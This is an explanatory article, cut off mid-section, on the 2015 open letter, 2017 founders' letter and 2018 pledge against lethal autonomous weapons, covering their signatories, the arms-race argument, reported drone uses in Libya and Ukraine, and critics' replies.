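# The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, the 2017 founders' letter and the 2018 pledge

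## What the two letters and the pledge say, and who signed them

Between 2015 and 2018, AI researchers and founders of AI and robotics companies made three public appeals against autonomous weapons: an open letter in July 2015, a letter to the members of a UN weapons treaty in August 2017 and a pledge in July 2018. The 2015 letter opens with the definition used in most of the later debate, that autonomous weapons "select and engage targets without human intervention". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that hunts for people who fit a preset description and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. Diplomats call the weapons that kill "lethal autonomous weapons", while campaigners and newspapers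 prefer "killer robots".

By 2015 a campaign and a diplomatic process on autonomous weapons already existed. Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012. They launched it in London the following April with a demand for a pre-emptive ban, as the campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) records. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject, and informal expert meetings followed in Geneva in May 2014 and April 2015. The CCW is a UN framework treaty from 1980 with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, and any member can propose a new one, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its members banned blinding lasers this way in 1995, before anyone had used them in war. They decide by consensus, so a single state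 can block a decision, which it could not do in the UN General Assembly, where the majority rules, as Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, explains in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

### The 2015 letter

The letter came out of the April 2015 meeting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, was one of the experts who spoke there. He describes the letter's origins in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). Human Rights Watch had emailed him in February 2013 to ask for his support, and his first idea was a professional code of conduct with a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. That idea is closer to the 2018 pledge than to the letter he later wrote. In Geneva he argued that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction.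 The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the American and British delegations did not. He and other supporters of a treaty concluded that presentations alone would not win the argument.

GBH (2015) credits Russell with the idea for the letter, and Communications of the ACM (2015) names him as one of the letter's primary authors. He and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, announced it on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main research conferences. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, hosts the text, verifies the signatures and keeps the list. Tegmark (2015), a co-founder of the institute, writes in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the institute also helped to organise the letter. The institute's website dates the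 page 9 February 2016, about six months after the letter was released.

The signatories make their only request in the last sentence, asking governments to prevent a military AI arms race through "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They argue that such a race would end in cheap weapons for everyone. Two qualifications make the request narrower than the opening definition. "Offensive" leaves room for defensive systems, and Russell remarked at the time that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, since they kill no one. "Meaningful human control" is the standard that a person must keep real judgement over an attack. The text defines neither term. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the vagueness about autonomy was deliberate, because it left diplomats something to bargain over at the end of a negotiation.

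The text also has no named addressee. The words "United Nations" do not appear in it, although Walsh presented it as an appeal to the UN in his launch article in The Conversation, *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built*, and said elsewhere that he hoped it would move the UN talks along.

Signing the letter committed nobody to anything further. The letter says that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, but this is a claim about the field, not a promise by the signer. Russell said explicitly that a researcher could consistently argue for a ban and still work on AI weapons, for instance to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack by a larger enemy.

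FLI sorts the signatures into two lists, one for AI and robotics researchers and one for "other endorsers". Russell and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, are on the researchers' list. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who drew much of the press attention, are on the endorsers' list, as an early copy of both lists in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) shows. On the eve of the launch, Communications of the ACM wrongly counted Musk and Hawking among the researchers. The distinction matters because the letter's authority rests on the claim that the people who could build these weapons do not want to. The researchers' list is better evidence for that claim, since it includes Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton of Google and 14 current or past presidents of AI and robotics associations. Twenty-one of Hassabis's staff also signed, according to the Campaign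 to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

The published totals for the 2015 letter differ mainly because it stayed open for signing. On launch day Walsh reported more than 1,000 researchers. A day later Tegmark gave over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others. The Portside copy, from later in 2015, lists 2,274 researchers and 12,904 others. By 15 January 2016 there were 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, and in May 2018 Kane gave nearly 4,000 and over 22,000. Russell's figures from 2022 are 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, so a figure of "30,000 AI researchers" combines the two groups. In May 2026 FLI's page showed 34,378 signatures in all, without a breakdown.

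### The founders' letter of 2017

The talks became more formal after the letter, but they did not become negotiations. In December 2016 the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, open to all members, and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. Walsh later said that the 2015 letter had helped to bring this about. It may have, but the members were already discussing the subject before the letter, and the campaign was also pressing them.

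The group's first session, due to open on 21 August 2017, did not take place. On 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to chair that year's CCW meeting, announced that there was no money for it because several states had not paid their dues. Brazil, the main debtor, had last paid its CCW contribution in 2010 and owed 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*. Schmitt (2017) reported in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks* that a second session was still planned for November, provided the funds arrived.

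Walsh, a key organiser of the new letter, timed its release for the day the experts were due to meet. He also sat on the conference committee of that year's IJCAI, which opened in Melbourne on 21 August. The press release went out on 20 August, but the letter gives the 21st as "today". In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders write to the CCW's members as people whose companies build technology that others could turn into weapons. They welcome the new expert group and its Indian chair, regret the cancelled session and urge the governments to double their efforts in November. They also offer their engineers' technical advice. Kane wrote nine months later that, as far as she knew, nobody had taken up the offer.

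The founders' request to governments is less definite than the one made in 2015. They ask governments to look for ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid destabilising effects, and close by asking them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" does not appear in the letter, but it is in the headline and first sentence of the press release from Walsh's university, which FLI republished as *Killer robots* (2017). News reports picked up the call for a ban from there. Morris (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the release, although his own article was headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*.

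Some of the founders wanted a ban. In the press release, Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, the first to sign, asked for one, and Russell called for a treaty. But a founder who preferred a code of conduct, or a political declaration without legal force, could honestly have signed the same text. France and Germany proposed a non-binding declaration of this kind to the expert group that November.

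The press release of 20 August 2017 gives 116 founders from 26 countries, the figure most accounts repeat. FLI's page now shows 110 signatures, but it counts entries, and many entries name several founders of one company. The 110 entries contain about 137 people, so the lower number does not mean that people withdrew. The list also stayed open to more companies after the launch.

The 2017 letter's signers include Musk, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, DeepMind's Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Russell, who signed this time as the founder of a company called Bayesian Logic. The organisers presented the letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies; before it, only Clearpath had formally called for a ban. But the signers were individual founders, and some had already sold the firm listed beside their name. Gary Marcus, for example, signed as founder of Geometric Intelligence, which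 Uber then owned. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the signers thought in 2017, but weaker evidence of any company's policy.

### The 2018 pledge

The expert group met in November 2017 and again in April 2018. By the end of the April session, the campaign counted 26 states in favour of a ban. China was new to the list, but it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons and said nothing about their development. Five states openly refused to start negotiating a treaty. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the group had to adopt its report by consensus, so these five could block a mandate to negotiate. In May, Kane judged such a mandate "very unlikely". Pressure was also growing inside the technology companies. That spring, some 3,100 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme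 that uses AI to analyse imagery and might help to improve drone strikes.

With governments making no progress, the organisers turned to the signers' own conduct. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge on 18 July 2018 in Stockholm, again at IJCAI, though the page on the institute's website is dated 6 June. FLI organised the pledge, and Walsh was again a key organiser. In the press release, published for the institute in *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), Tegmark described the pledge as a move "from talk to action".

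The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) starts from the moral principle that no one should delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life. The signers call on governments to create strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. They say that because such rules do not yet exist, they will hold themselves to a high standard. They promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The hypothetical researcher Russell described in 2015, who builds AI weapons for national defence while arguing for a ban, could not sign the pledge and keep his job.

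The 2018 pledge covers trade and use as well as engineering. The word "support" could also cover investors and suppliers, though the text does not define its limits. The pledge creates no body to check on the signers and sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Its request to governments is again looser than in 2015, since "norms, regulations and laws" could mean a treaty or something short of one.

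The 2018 pledge covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, the same definition as in the 2015 letter but with the word "lethal" added. Conn's press release explains that the new wording excludes drones under human control, and also autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human. The pledge itself does not state these exclusions.

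Both organisations and individuals could sign the pledge. At the launch, more than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 people from 90 countries had signed. The Future of Life Institute's page showed 5,218 signatures in August 2026. The two lists need to be read separately here too, because an individual's signature does not bind an employer. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* lists Google DeepMind first among the organisations, which also include Clearpath, University College London and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. Google itself is not listed, although Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, and many of its engineers signed as individuals. Musk also signed as an individual, and none of the companies listed after his name, among them SpaceX, Tesla and OpenAI, is on the list of organisations.

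The three texts compare as follows.

| | 2015 letter | Founders' letter (2017) | Pledge (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | None named; the organisers had the UN talks in mind | The member states of the CCW | Governments; also companies and individuals, as possible signers |
| Request | A ban | Means to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and avoid destabilising effects | Strong international norms, regulations and laws |
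| Weapons covered | Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Lethal autonomous weapons, without a definition | Lethal autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention |
| Commitment by the signer | None | None, apart from an offer of technical advice | To take no part in developing, making, trading or using them, and to give no support |

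## The signatories' case: an arms race that ends in cheap weapons for everyone

The three appeals make different requests, but they share a fear that an arms race in autonomous weapons would end badly even for the countries that started it. The signatories of the 2015 letter made the case most fully, in one dense paragraph of the text on the Future of Life Institute's website. It has six steps:

1. Armed forces could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", as far as the technology is concerned.
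2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, others will follow, and a global arms race becomes almost inevitable.
3. The weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply.
4. Sooner or later they will reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. Such users will find them ideal for assassinations, for subduing a population and for killing the members of one ethnic group.
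6. Governments should therefore stop the race before it starts.

The letter does not explain why rivals would have to follow. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), which campaigners published in Scientific American about a week later, gives a reason. It argues that in an arms race, each state serves its short-term interests but harms its own long-term interests and everyone else's. A state that holds back while its rival builds is worse off, so both build, and both end up less secure than if neither had. Restraint by one country cannot solve this problem, but a ban that binds every country could.

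The argument also appeals particularly to the strongest countries. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (Aguirre, 2020) that the major powers owe their lead to decades of technical advantage and heavy spending on equipment and training. A new kind of weapon that improves as quickly as software does would cancel much of that lead. Russell had also appealed to self-interest in his Geneva talk, because he doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrust one another's morals.

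### Kalashnikovs, not nuclear weapons

The letter's best-known phrase is the prediction that autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The Kalashnikov is a Soviet assault rifle from the late 1940s. Factories in many countries copied it, and guerrillas and gangs as well as armies have used it. The comparison implies that autonomous weapons will be cheap and widespread, and that the states that first made them will have no say in who uses them.

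The signatories describe autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. They compare autonomous and nuclear weapons in how much each changes war, but contrast them in how easily they spread. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which other countries can watch for. If autonomous weapons need no such materials, governments cannot confine them to a few states by guarding the ingredients. This is a good reason for the signatories to ask for a ban before production starts rather than controls afterwards.

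The Kalashnikov comparison understates the danger in one respect, since a rifle needs a person to fire it. An autonomous weapon by definition needs no human supervisor, so Russell points out that one attacker could launch a great many at once, or a million in a scenario he calls speculative. The scale of an attack would then depend on how many weapons someone could buy rather than how many people would fight for them. Aguirre uses this point to define a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person cause many deaths without an army or a similar organisation. His definition includes some autonomous weapons but excludes tanks. Russell adds that an attacker could select victims by age, sex or ethnic group, and that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

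### Why the letter sets casualties aside

Much of the debate in 2015 was about whether machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The signatories discuss casualties in one sentence, where they note that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties but also lowers the threshold for going to war. They then turn to what they call the key question, whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) takes up the point about the threshold, arguing that machines are already replacing soldiers in many battlefield roles, which makes an offensive war politically easier to wage.

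Russell came to think that both sides of the debate over accuracy were missing the larger issue. Human Rights Watch had warned him that a robot might mistake children with toy guns for fighters. The American and British delegations answered such warnings by saying that automation would make attacks more precise. Their argument depends on armies using autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against other kinds of target, civilian deaths could rise even while each weapon makes fewer mistakes.

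This makes the argument robust, because better targeting software does not remove the problem it describes, but also heavily dependent on a forecast. If the weapons stay expensive, or if only a few careful armies have them, most of the 2015 case no longer holds.

### Backlash, precedent and blame

Some of the signatories' other reasons, such as protecting their field's reputation, do not depend on an arms race. They say most AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" by building autonomous weapons, since a public backlash could deprive society of AI's benefits. A single notorious massacre might be enough to cause such a backlash. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see a related danger to the free exchange of ideas in AI research.

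The signatories cite as precedents the chemists and biologists who supported the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, and the physicists who supported the treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Biological weapons are the closest parallel. According to Russell, a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, came to believe that the weapons would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Britain helped to start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. So at least one superpower has given up a weapon partly because others could acquire it cheaply, although critics dispute how far the analogy holds.

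The 2018 pledge adds a moral objection to letting machines make decisions to take life for which other people, or nobody, will be culpable. The campaigners in Scientific American had similarly argued in 2015 that if nobody knows what target a weapon will pick, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths. Supporters of the weapons reply, as Russell reports, that the law already covers people who launch an attack with criminal intent or criminal negligence. This is a fair answer to the worry that nobody will be to blame. It answers less well the pledge's objection to other people being culpable, because a commander convicted of negligence would still be answering for a choice that a machine made.

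Even where the law is clear, investigators might be unable to establish who was responsible for an attack. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, warns in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

### An early test of agreement on AI

Aguirre's further reason for controlling autonomous weapons is that states could practise on them before they face artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He sees the same difficulties in both: a race that comes naturally and is dangerous, military involvement, secrecy, and systems that are dangerous at first because they are incompetent and later because they are competent. The institutions needed to manage a race to AGI have to be built, he argues, and most existing bodies on AI governance deliberately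 leave out military questions. Autonomous weapons are unpopular with the public and with AI researchers, and in 2020 few companies were making money from them. He therefore called them the easiest available chance for military powers to coordinate successfully.

A commenter under the essay objected that a ban on autonomous weapons would lose a chance to practise developing a technology safely, which is the aim with AGI, rather than prohibiting it. The commenter also doubted that autonomous weapons were an easy case, because defence companies could come to lobby for them and agreement would become harder as the weapons proved useful in battle. Civilian AI or supercomputing, the commenter suggested, might be easier places to start.

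Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. But he wants states to learn to decide together which decisions to hand to machines, and then to enforce the answer. An agreement on something militaries do not care about would teach them little. This answers the first objection well but makes the second more serious, because the test is valuable only if militaries care about the outcome, and they may fail it for the same reason. The war in Ukraine has since given militaries more reason to care.

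### What has happened since 2015

Headlines use "AI drone" for three different kinds of machine. A person flies a remotely piloted drone and chooses what it hits. A person also chooses the target for a drone with last-stretch guidance, but software locks on and steers the final part of the flight. A self-targeting drone searches for and picks its target without a person. Only self-targeting drones meet the 2015 letter's definition of an autonomous weapon.

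The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible much sooner than most others did at the time. Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners expected them in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". As late as November 2017, the Russian ambassador told him that they could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

The earliest reported use was in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made drones had been programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. Russell cites the panel as evidence that Kargu drones autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, but the word "autonomously" is his. The panel described the drones' capabilities more clearly than their actual use, and Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) points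 out that the panel's report leaves unclear whether the drones killed anyone.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a more direct claim in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, said that Ukraine had sent ten self-targeting quadcopters to the front two years earlier, set to attack anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. If true, this is very close to the letter's example of a quadcopter that hunts people. But the only source for the claim is Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. A Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні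 дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

The best physical evidence comes from a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises The New York Times's investigation. Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of several drones from attacks on the city and found small computers made by Nvidia but no antennas for contact with an operator. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that the drone was to choose what to hit there, such as a propane tank. The computer was not encrypted, so they could read in its code which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. In this case, at least, investigators could learn more from a weapon without a data link than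 Mako feared.

The evidence is limited because the investigators belong to one side in the war and the newspaper's photographs show two other drones, not the one involved in the deaths. Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at a Washington think tank, drew a more modest conclusion, calling the chips the best proof that Russia is experimenting with AI. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that the drone crashed into a wall and that its debris killed the three people. So a person chose the site and the software probably chose an object, but no software chose those three people as targets. The case goes beyond guidance over the last stretch of a flight but falls short of a weapon that seeks out people to attack.

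Even on a cautious reading of the evidence, a self-targeting weapon had probably killed people within eleven years of the 2015 letter, so the signatories' forecast was more accurate than forecasts of 20 or 30 years.

Russia and Ukraine are behaving much as the argument predicts, with each rival following the other. Ukraine says Russia has been testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Meduza also reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said his own country is testing such systems in Crimea, with no known deaths so far. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents Ukraine's work on battlefield AI as a way to counter Russia. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting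 altogether.

But the race grew out of a war, whereas the signatories had imagined a major power pushing ahead and the rest of the world reacting. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukraine went first, though it was not a leading military power in 2015. Dubow (2026) points out in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that Russia has struggled in AI generally, yet Russia built its drone anyway. Both cases suggest that the barrier to entry is lower than the signatories assumed.

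The United States has moved towards autonomy while officially keeping a person in charge of the decision to kill. A Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban self-targeting weapons, and Mako notes in Small Wars Journal that it leaves some doubt about what "appropriate" means. In August 2023 the department announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In 2018 China favoured a ban only on using self-targeting weapons, which would have left it free to build them. None of the strikes described above was American or Chinese. The largest powers are therefore racing to develop military autonomy, but the evidence for a race to field self-targeting weapons comes mainly from one war.

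The claim that these weapons would be cheap has held up well for the parts. Meduza puts the price of the Nvidia computer at a few hundred dollars. In 2020 Aguirre estimated that mass production could bring the price of a whole small weapon down to about $100. The commenter under his essay replied that drones with a useful range cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. That looks more realistic so far, though any army could afford either price.

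The letter was also right that scarce raw materials would not be an obstacle, but it did not address chips, which few companies can make and whose sale governments can restrict. Russia's drones contained Nvidia computers even though Nvidia does not sell them in Russia. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, explains that these computers are available through resale markets.

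Mass production of self-targeting drones has not visibly begun. Ukraine reports making millions of drones a year, but that total covers every kind, and a person chooses the target for nearly all of them. Fuchs (2026) reports in *KI am Schlachtfeld* that both sides use drones in huge numbers and increasingly fly them with the help of AI. According to Meduza, the only AI targeting used on a large scale so far is guidance over the last stretch of flight. The reported self-targeting attacks involved small groups, with ten drones near Chasiv Yar and about six in the attack on the petrol station. Even activists who want a ban, and so have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread, say they have been used in select instances but not rolled out widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

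The least tested part of the forecast is that the weapons would reach terrorists, dictators and the black market. In each of the cases above, a state or an internationally recognised government used the weapons. Armed groups have adopted cheap drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from adapted hobby drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but people flew those drones and chose the targets. The commenter under Aguirre's essay argued that a non-state group could not produce self-targeting drones by the hundred thousand, and nothing since then contradicts that, though a smaller attack would need far fewer.

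The signatories gave no date for this step, so the absence of a case in eleven years doesn't refute it. Some evidence supports it. Russell notes that the Turkish drones reached Libya despite a complete UN arms embargo, and Russia obtained its computers through resellers. Some of the drones sent against Zaporizhzhia also failed to explode, which left their unencrypted software available to whoever found them. The signatories most feared that an attacker would use such weapons to pick out and kill one ethnic group, but no such attack appears in these reports.

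## The critics' case, and the replies to it

Critics began answering the 2015 letter the day it came out. They doubted that a ban was the right response to robotic killing, or thought the signatories had argued badly for one, but most did not welcome such killing.

### Machines that might spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, bases his case on how badly people behave in war. Soldiers avenge dead comrades, misread unclear orders and come to see the enemy as less than human, and some enjoy killing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he gives four reasons why a machine might follow the laws of war better than a soldier. It doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed a target. Engineers can build it without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. It can combine information from more sources,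 and do so faster, before it fires. In a unit of soldiers and robots, it could also monitor everyone's behaviour and report abuses, which might deter some of them.

Arkin thinks that if robots proved better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them. But engineers have not solved problems such as recognising a soldier who is no longer able to fight. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate printed in Communications of the ACM, he would allow robots only on narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. They would work alongside soldiers, in wars between states where few civilians are nearby, and a person could override them. Until robots can outperform soldiers, he supports a moratorium on developing and deploying them rather than a ban, which might end the research before anyone knows what it can achieve.

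Evan Ackerman, a journalist who covers robotics, made the argument less guardedly the week the letter appeared. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him at length. He reasons that a self-driving car that is 5 percent safer than a human driver is worth having even though it sometimes crashes, and that the same is true of armed robots.

The signatories' side replied that these arguments apply to only one battlefield at a time. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale who wants a ban, grants the benefits in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (Wallach, 2015). But he argues that a single war could cancel them if a robot started it by accident or a leader started it because he expected to lose no troops. Walsh also complained that critics never say where an arms race would end.

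Arkin's argument fails as an answer to the letter, which is about everyone else who would get the weapons besides an army that wants to obey the law. He considers such an army, so both he and the letter can be right. The self-targeting quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly sent to the front had none of his safeguards. But he is right that a ban would make careful armies give up a possible way to kill fewer civilians.

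The two sides were closer than they sounded. The signatories asked for a ban only on weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and Arkin wants human overrides in order to keep such control. His moratorium would also have stopped the same deployments in 2015. They differ on what should happen if the research succeeds. Arkin would then introduce the robots gradually, but the arms-race argument would still support a ban, because countries would have more reason to compete for better weapons.

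### Whether a ban could work

Ackerman also thought that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* paraphrases him as saying that no ban would mean anything to the people who want to build them. *Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark, Russell and Walsh replied to him jointly. The philosopher Jai Galliott, who had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, calls UN bans "virtually useless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015), and tells doubters to ask anyone who has lost a leg to a recently laid landmine.

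Two weeks after Galliott's article appeared, Walsh (2015) replied in The Conversation with *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, citing earlier weapons bans as precedents. Walsh credits the treaty against anti-personnel mines with the destruction of 46 million of them. China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the ban on those took effect, but no army was using them in battle. Walsh argues that stigma has limited a weapon's use even where states have broken a ban or refused to join it, as with chemical weapons.

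Galliott's claim is therefore too strong. It also undermines his own alternative, better regulation, because the "bad guys" who ignore bans can ignore regulations too.

But the record is also worse than Walsh's list implies. He counts biological weapons among the clear successes, although the convention against them provides for no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they had decided they might need mines.

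This fits a pattern that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe in slides for a 2024 conference talk: "Weapons that get banned tend to be both inhumane and not very effective". They would prefer that nobody had developed killer robots, but think the weapons are now too useful for a ban to win support. They propose limits on use and autonomy instead. Wallach had already conceded in 2015 that autonomous weapons, unlike landmines, have some clear benefits, that states would struggle to agree on terms, and that no inspection system would be foolproof.

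The precedents fit worst on inspection. An inspector can count mines or take samples at a chemical plant, but a remotely piloted drone and a self-targeting one can be the same aircraft running different software, and its owner can change the software after the inspector has left. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons in service are able to act autonomously and are semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy.

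Software's many civilian uses are less of an obstacle. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who sympathises with a ban, told Gizmodo that he could hardly imagine one working, because armies could turn almost any AI research to war. Existing treaties address this problem by defining the weapon by its purpose, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances and waterworks may still use chlorine. A treaty on autonomous weapons likewise would not have to outlaw image recognition.

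Such a treaty could probably do more about use and mass production than about research. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could work out a drone's targets from its wreckage, which no factory visit would have revealed, though encryption would have stopped them. Russell estimated in an interview with Crowder (2017) that a single quadcopter that finds a particular person by face could be built in a few months. He guessed that mass-producing a miniature, weaponised version would require a wartime crash programme and take less than two years. He denied that a treaty would be pointless. It would not stop a skilled amateur, but it could stop arms manufacturers from making the weapons by the million, and the number of weapons worries him most.

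The critics are right that a ban on a weapon armies value would sometimes be broken, and that the precedents the signatories cite understate how often. But this doesn't show that the ban would be worthless.

### Offensive and defensive weapons

Galliott also objected that the weapons in question already exist. The Australian navy has for years used close-in weapon systems, computer-controlled guns that protect a ship from missiles. In automatic mode, such a gun detects and assesses a threat, aims and fires by itself, which meets the letter's definition. Nobody minds, he said, because the guns are used far out at sea, where they are very unlikely to hit a civilian. He concluded that the law should restrict where and how armed forces use such weapons.

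Walsh replied that the Phalanx, the gun Galliott had in mind, is a defensive weapon, and that the signatories asked for a ban only on offensive ones. This answers the Phalanx example but relies on a distinction that the letter does not explain. Walsh also argued, soundly, that it makes no difference whether the weapons already exist, since landmines existed when states banned them.

Another of Walsh's examples shows the difficulty. Galliott had argued that no robot kills without human intervention, because people program it and commanders decide to use it. Walsh answered with the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea. He said that in automatic mode it will kill a person up to four kilometres away who does not clearly surrender. But a gun that guards a border is defensive by any ordinary meaning of the word, so Walsh's proposed ban might well permit it.

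A critic who declined to sign, writing in The Conversation, suspected that the exemption was political, because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and several Gulf states had spent billions on systems such as Phalanx and the Patriot anti-aircraft and anti-missile system, and would never support a ban that included them. If so, the exemption made political sense, but the line between defensive and offensive weapons is still unclear, because the same armed drone can patrol a base one day and attack a village the next.

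A distinction between weapons that target objects and weapons that target people works better. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* exempts some autonomous weapons from special approval, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base by hitting incoming objects. The organisers of the 2018 pledge made a similar distinction when they explained that "lethal" excluded systems that only defend against other weapons. Even this distinction is imperfect, because objects can have people inside them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

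Governments were no clearer about the terms than the signatories were. The day after the letter's launch, the Washington think tank CNAS (2015) noted that states at the April talks had used incompatible definitions. Some counted existing systems as autonomous weapons, while Britain said such weapons "do not and may never" exist. By 2016 nearly all the states in the talks had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", according to Communications of the ACM, though they disagreed about what it meant.

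Galliott also suspected that the signatories really feared robots with minds of their own. Walsh pointed out that the letter does not mention sentience. But Galliott was not wholly wrong about the signatories' motives. In the Gizmodo article, a signatory wrote that he wanted to avoid a race between AI systems too intelligent for people to follow.

### A line-by-line analysis of the letter

The most detailed criticism of the 2015 letter is *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), by the French computing researchers Ganascia and Tessier and the American philosopher Powers. They share the signatories' unease about the weapons but think the letter's argument does not support a ban.

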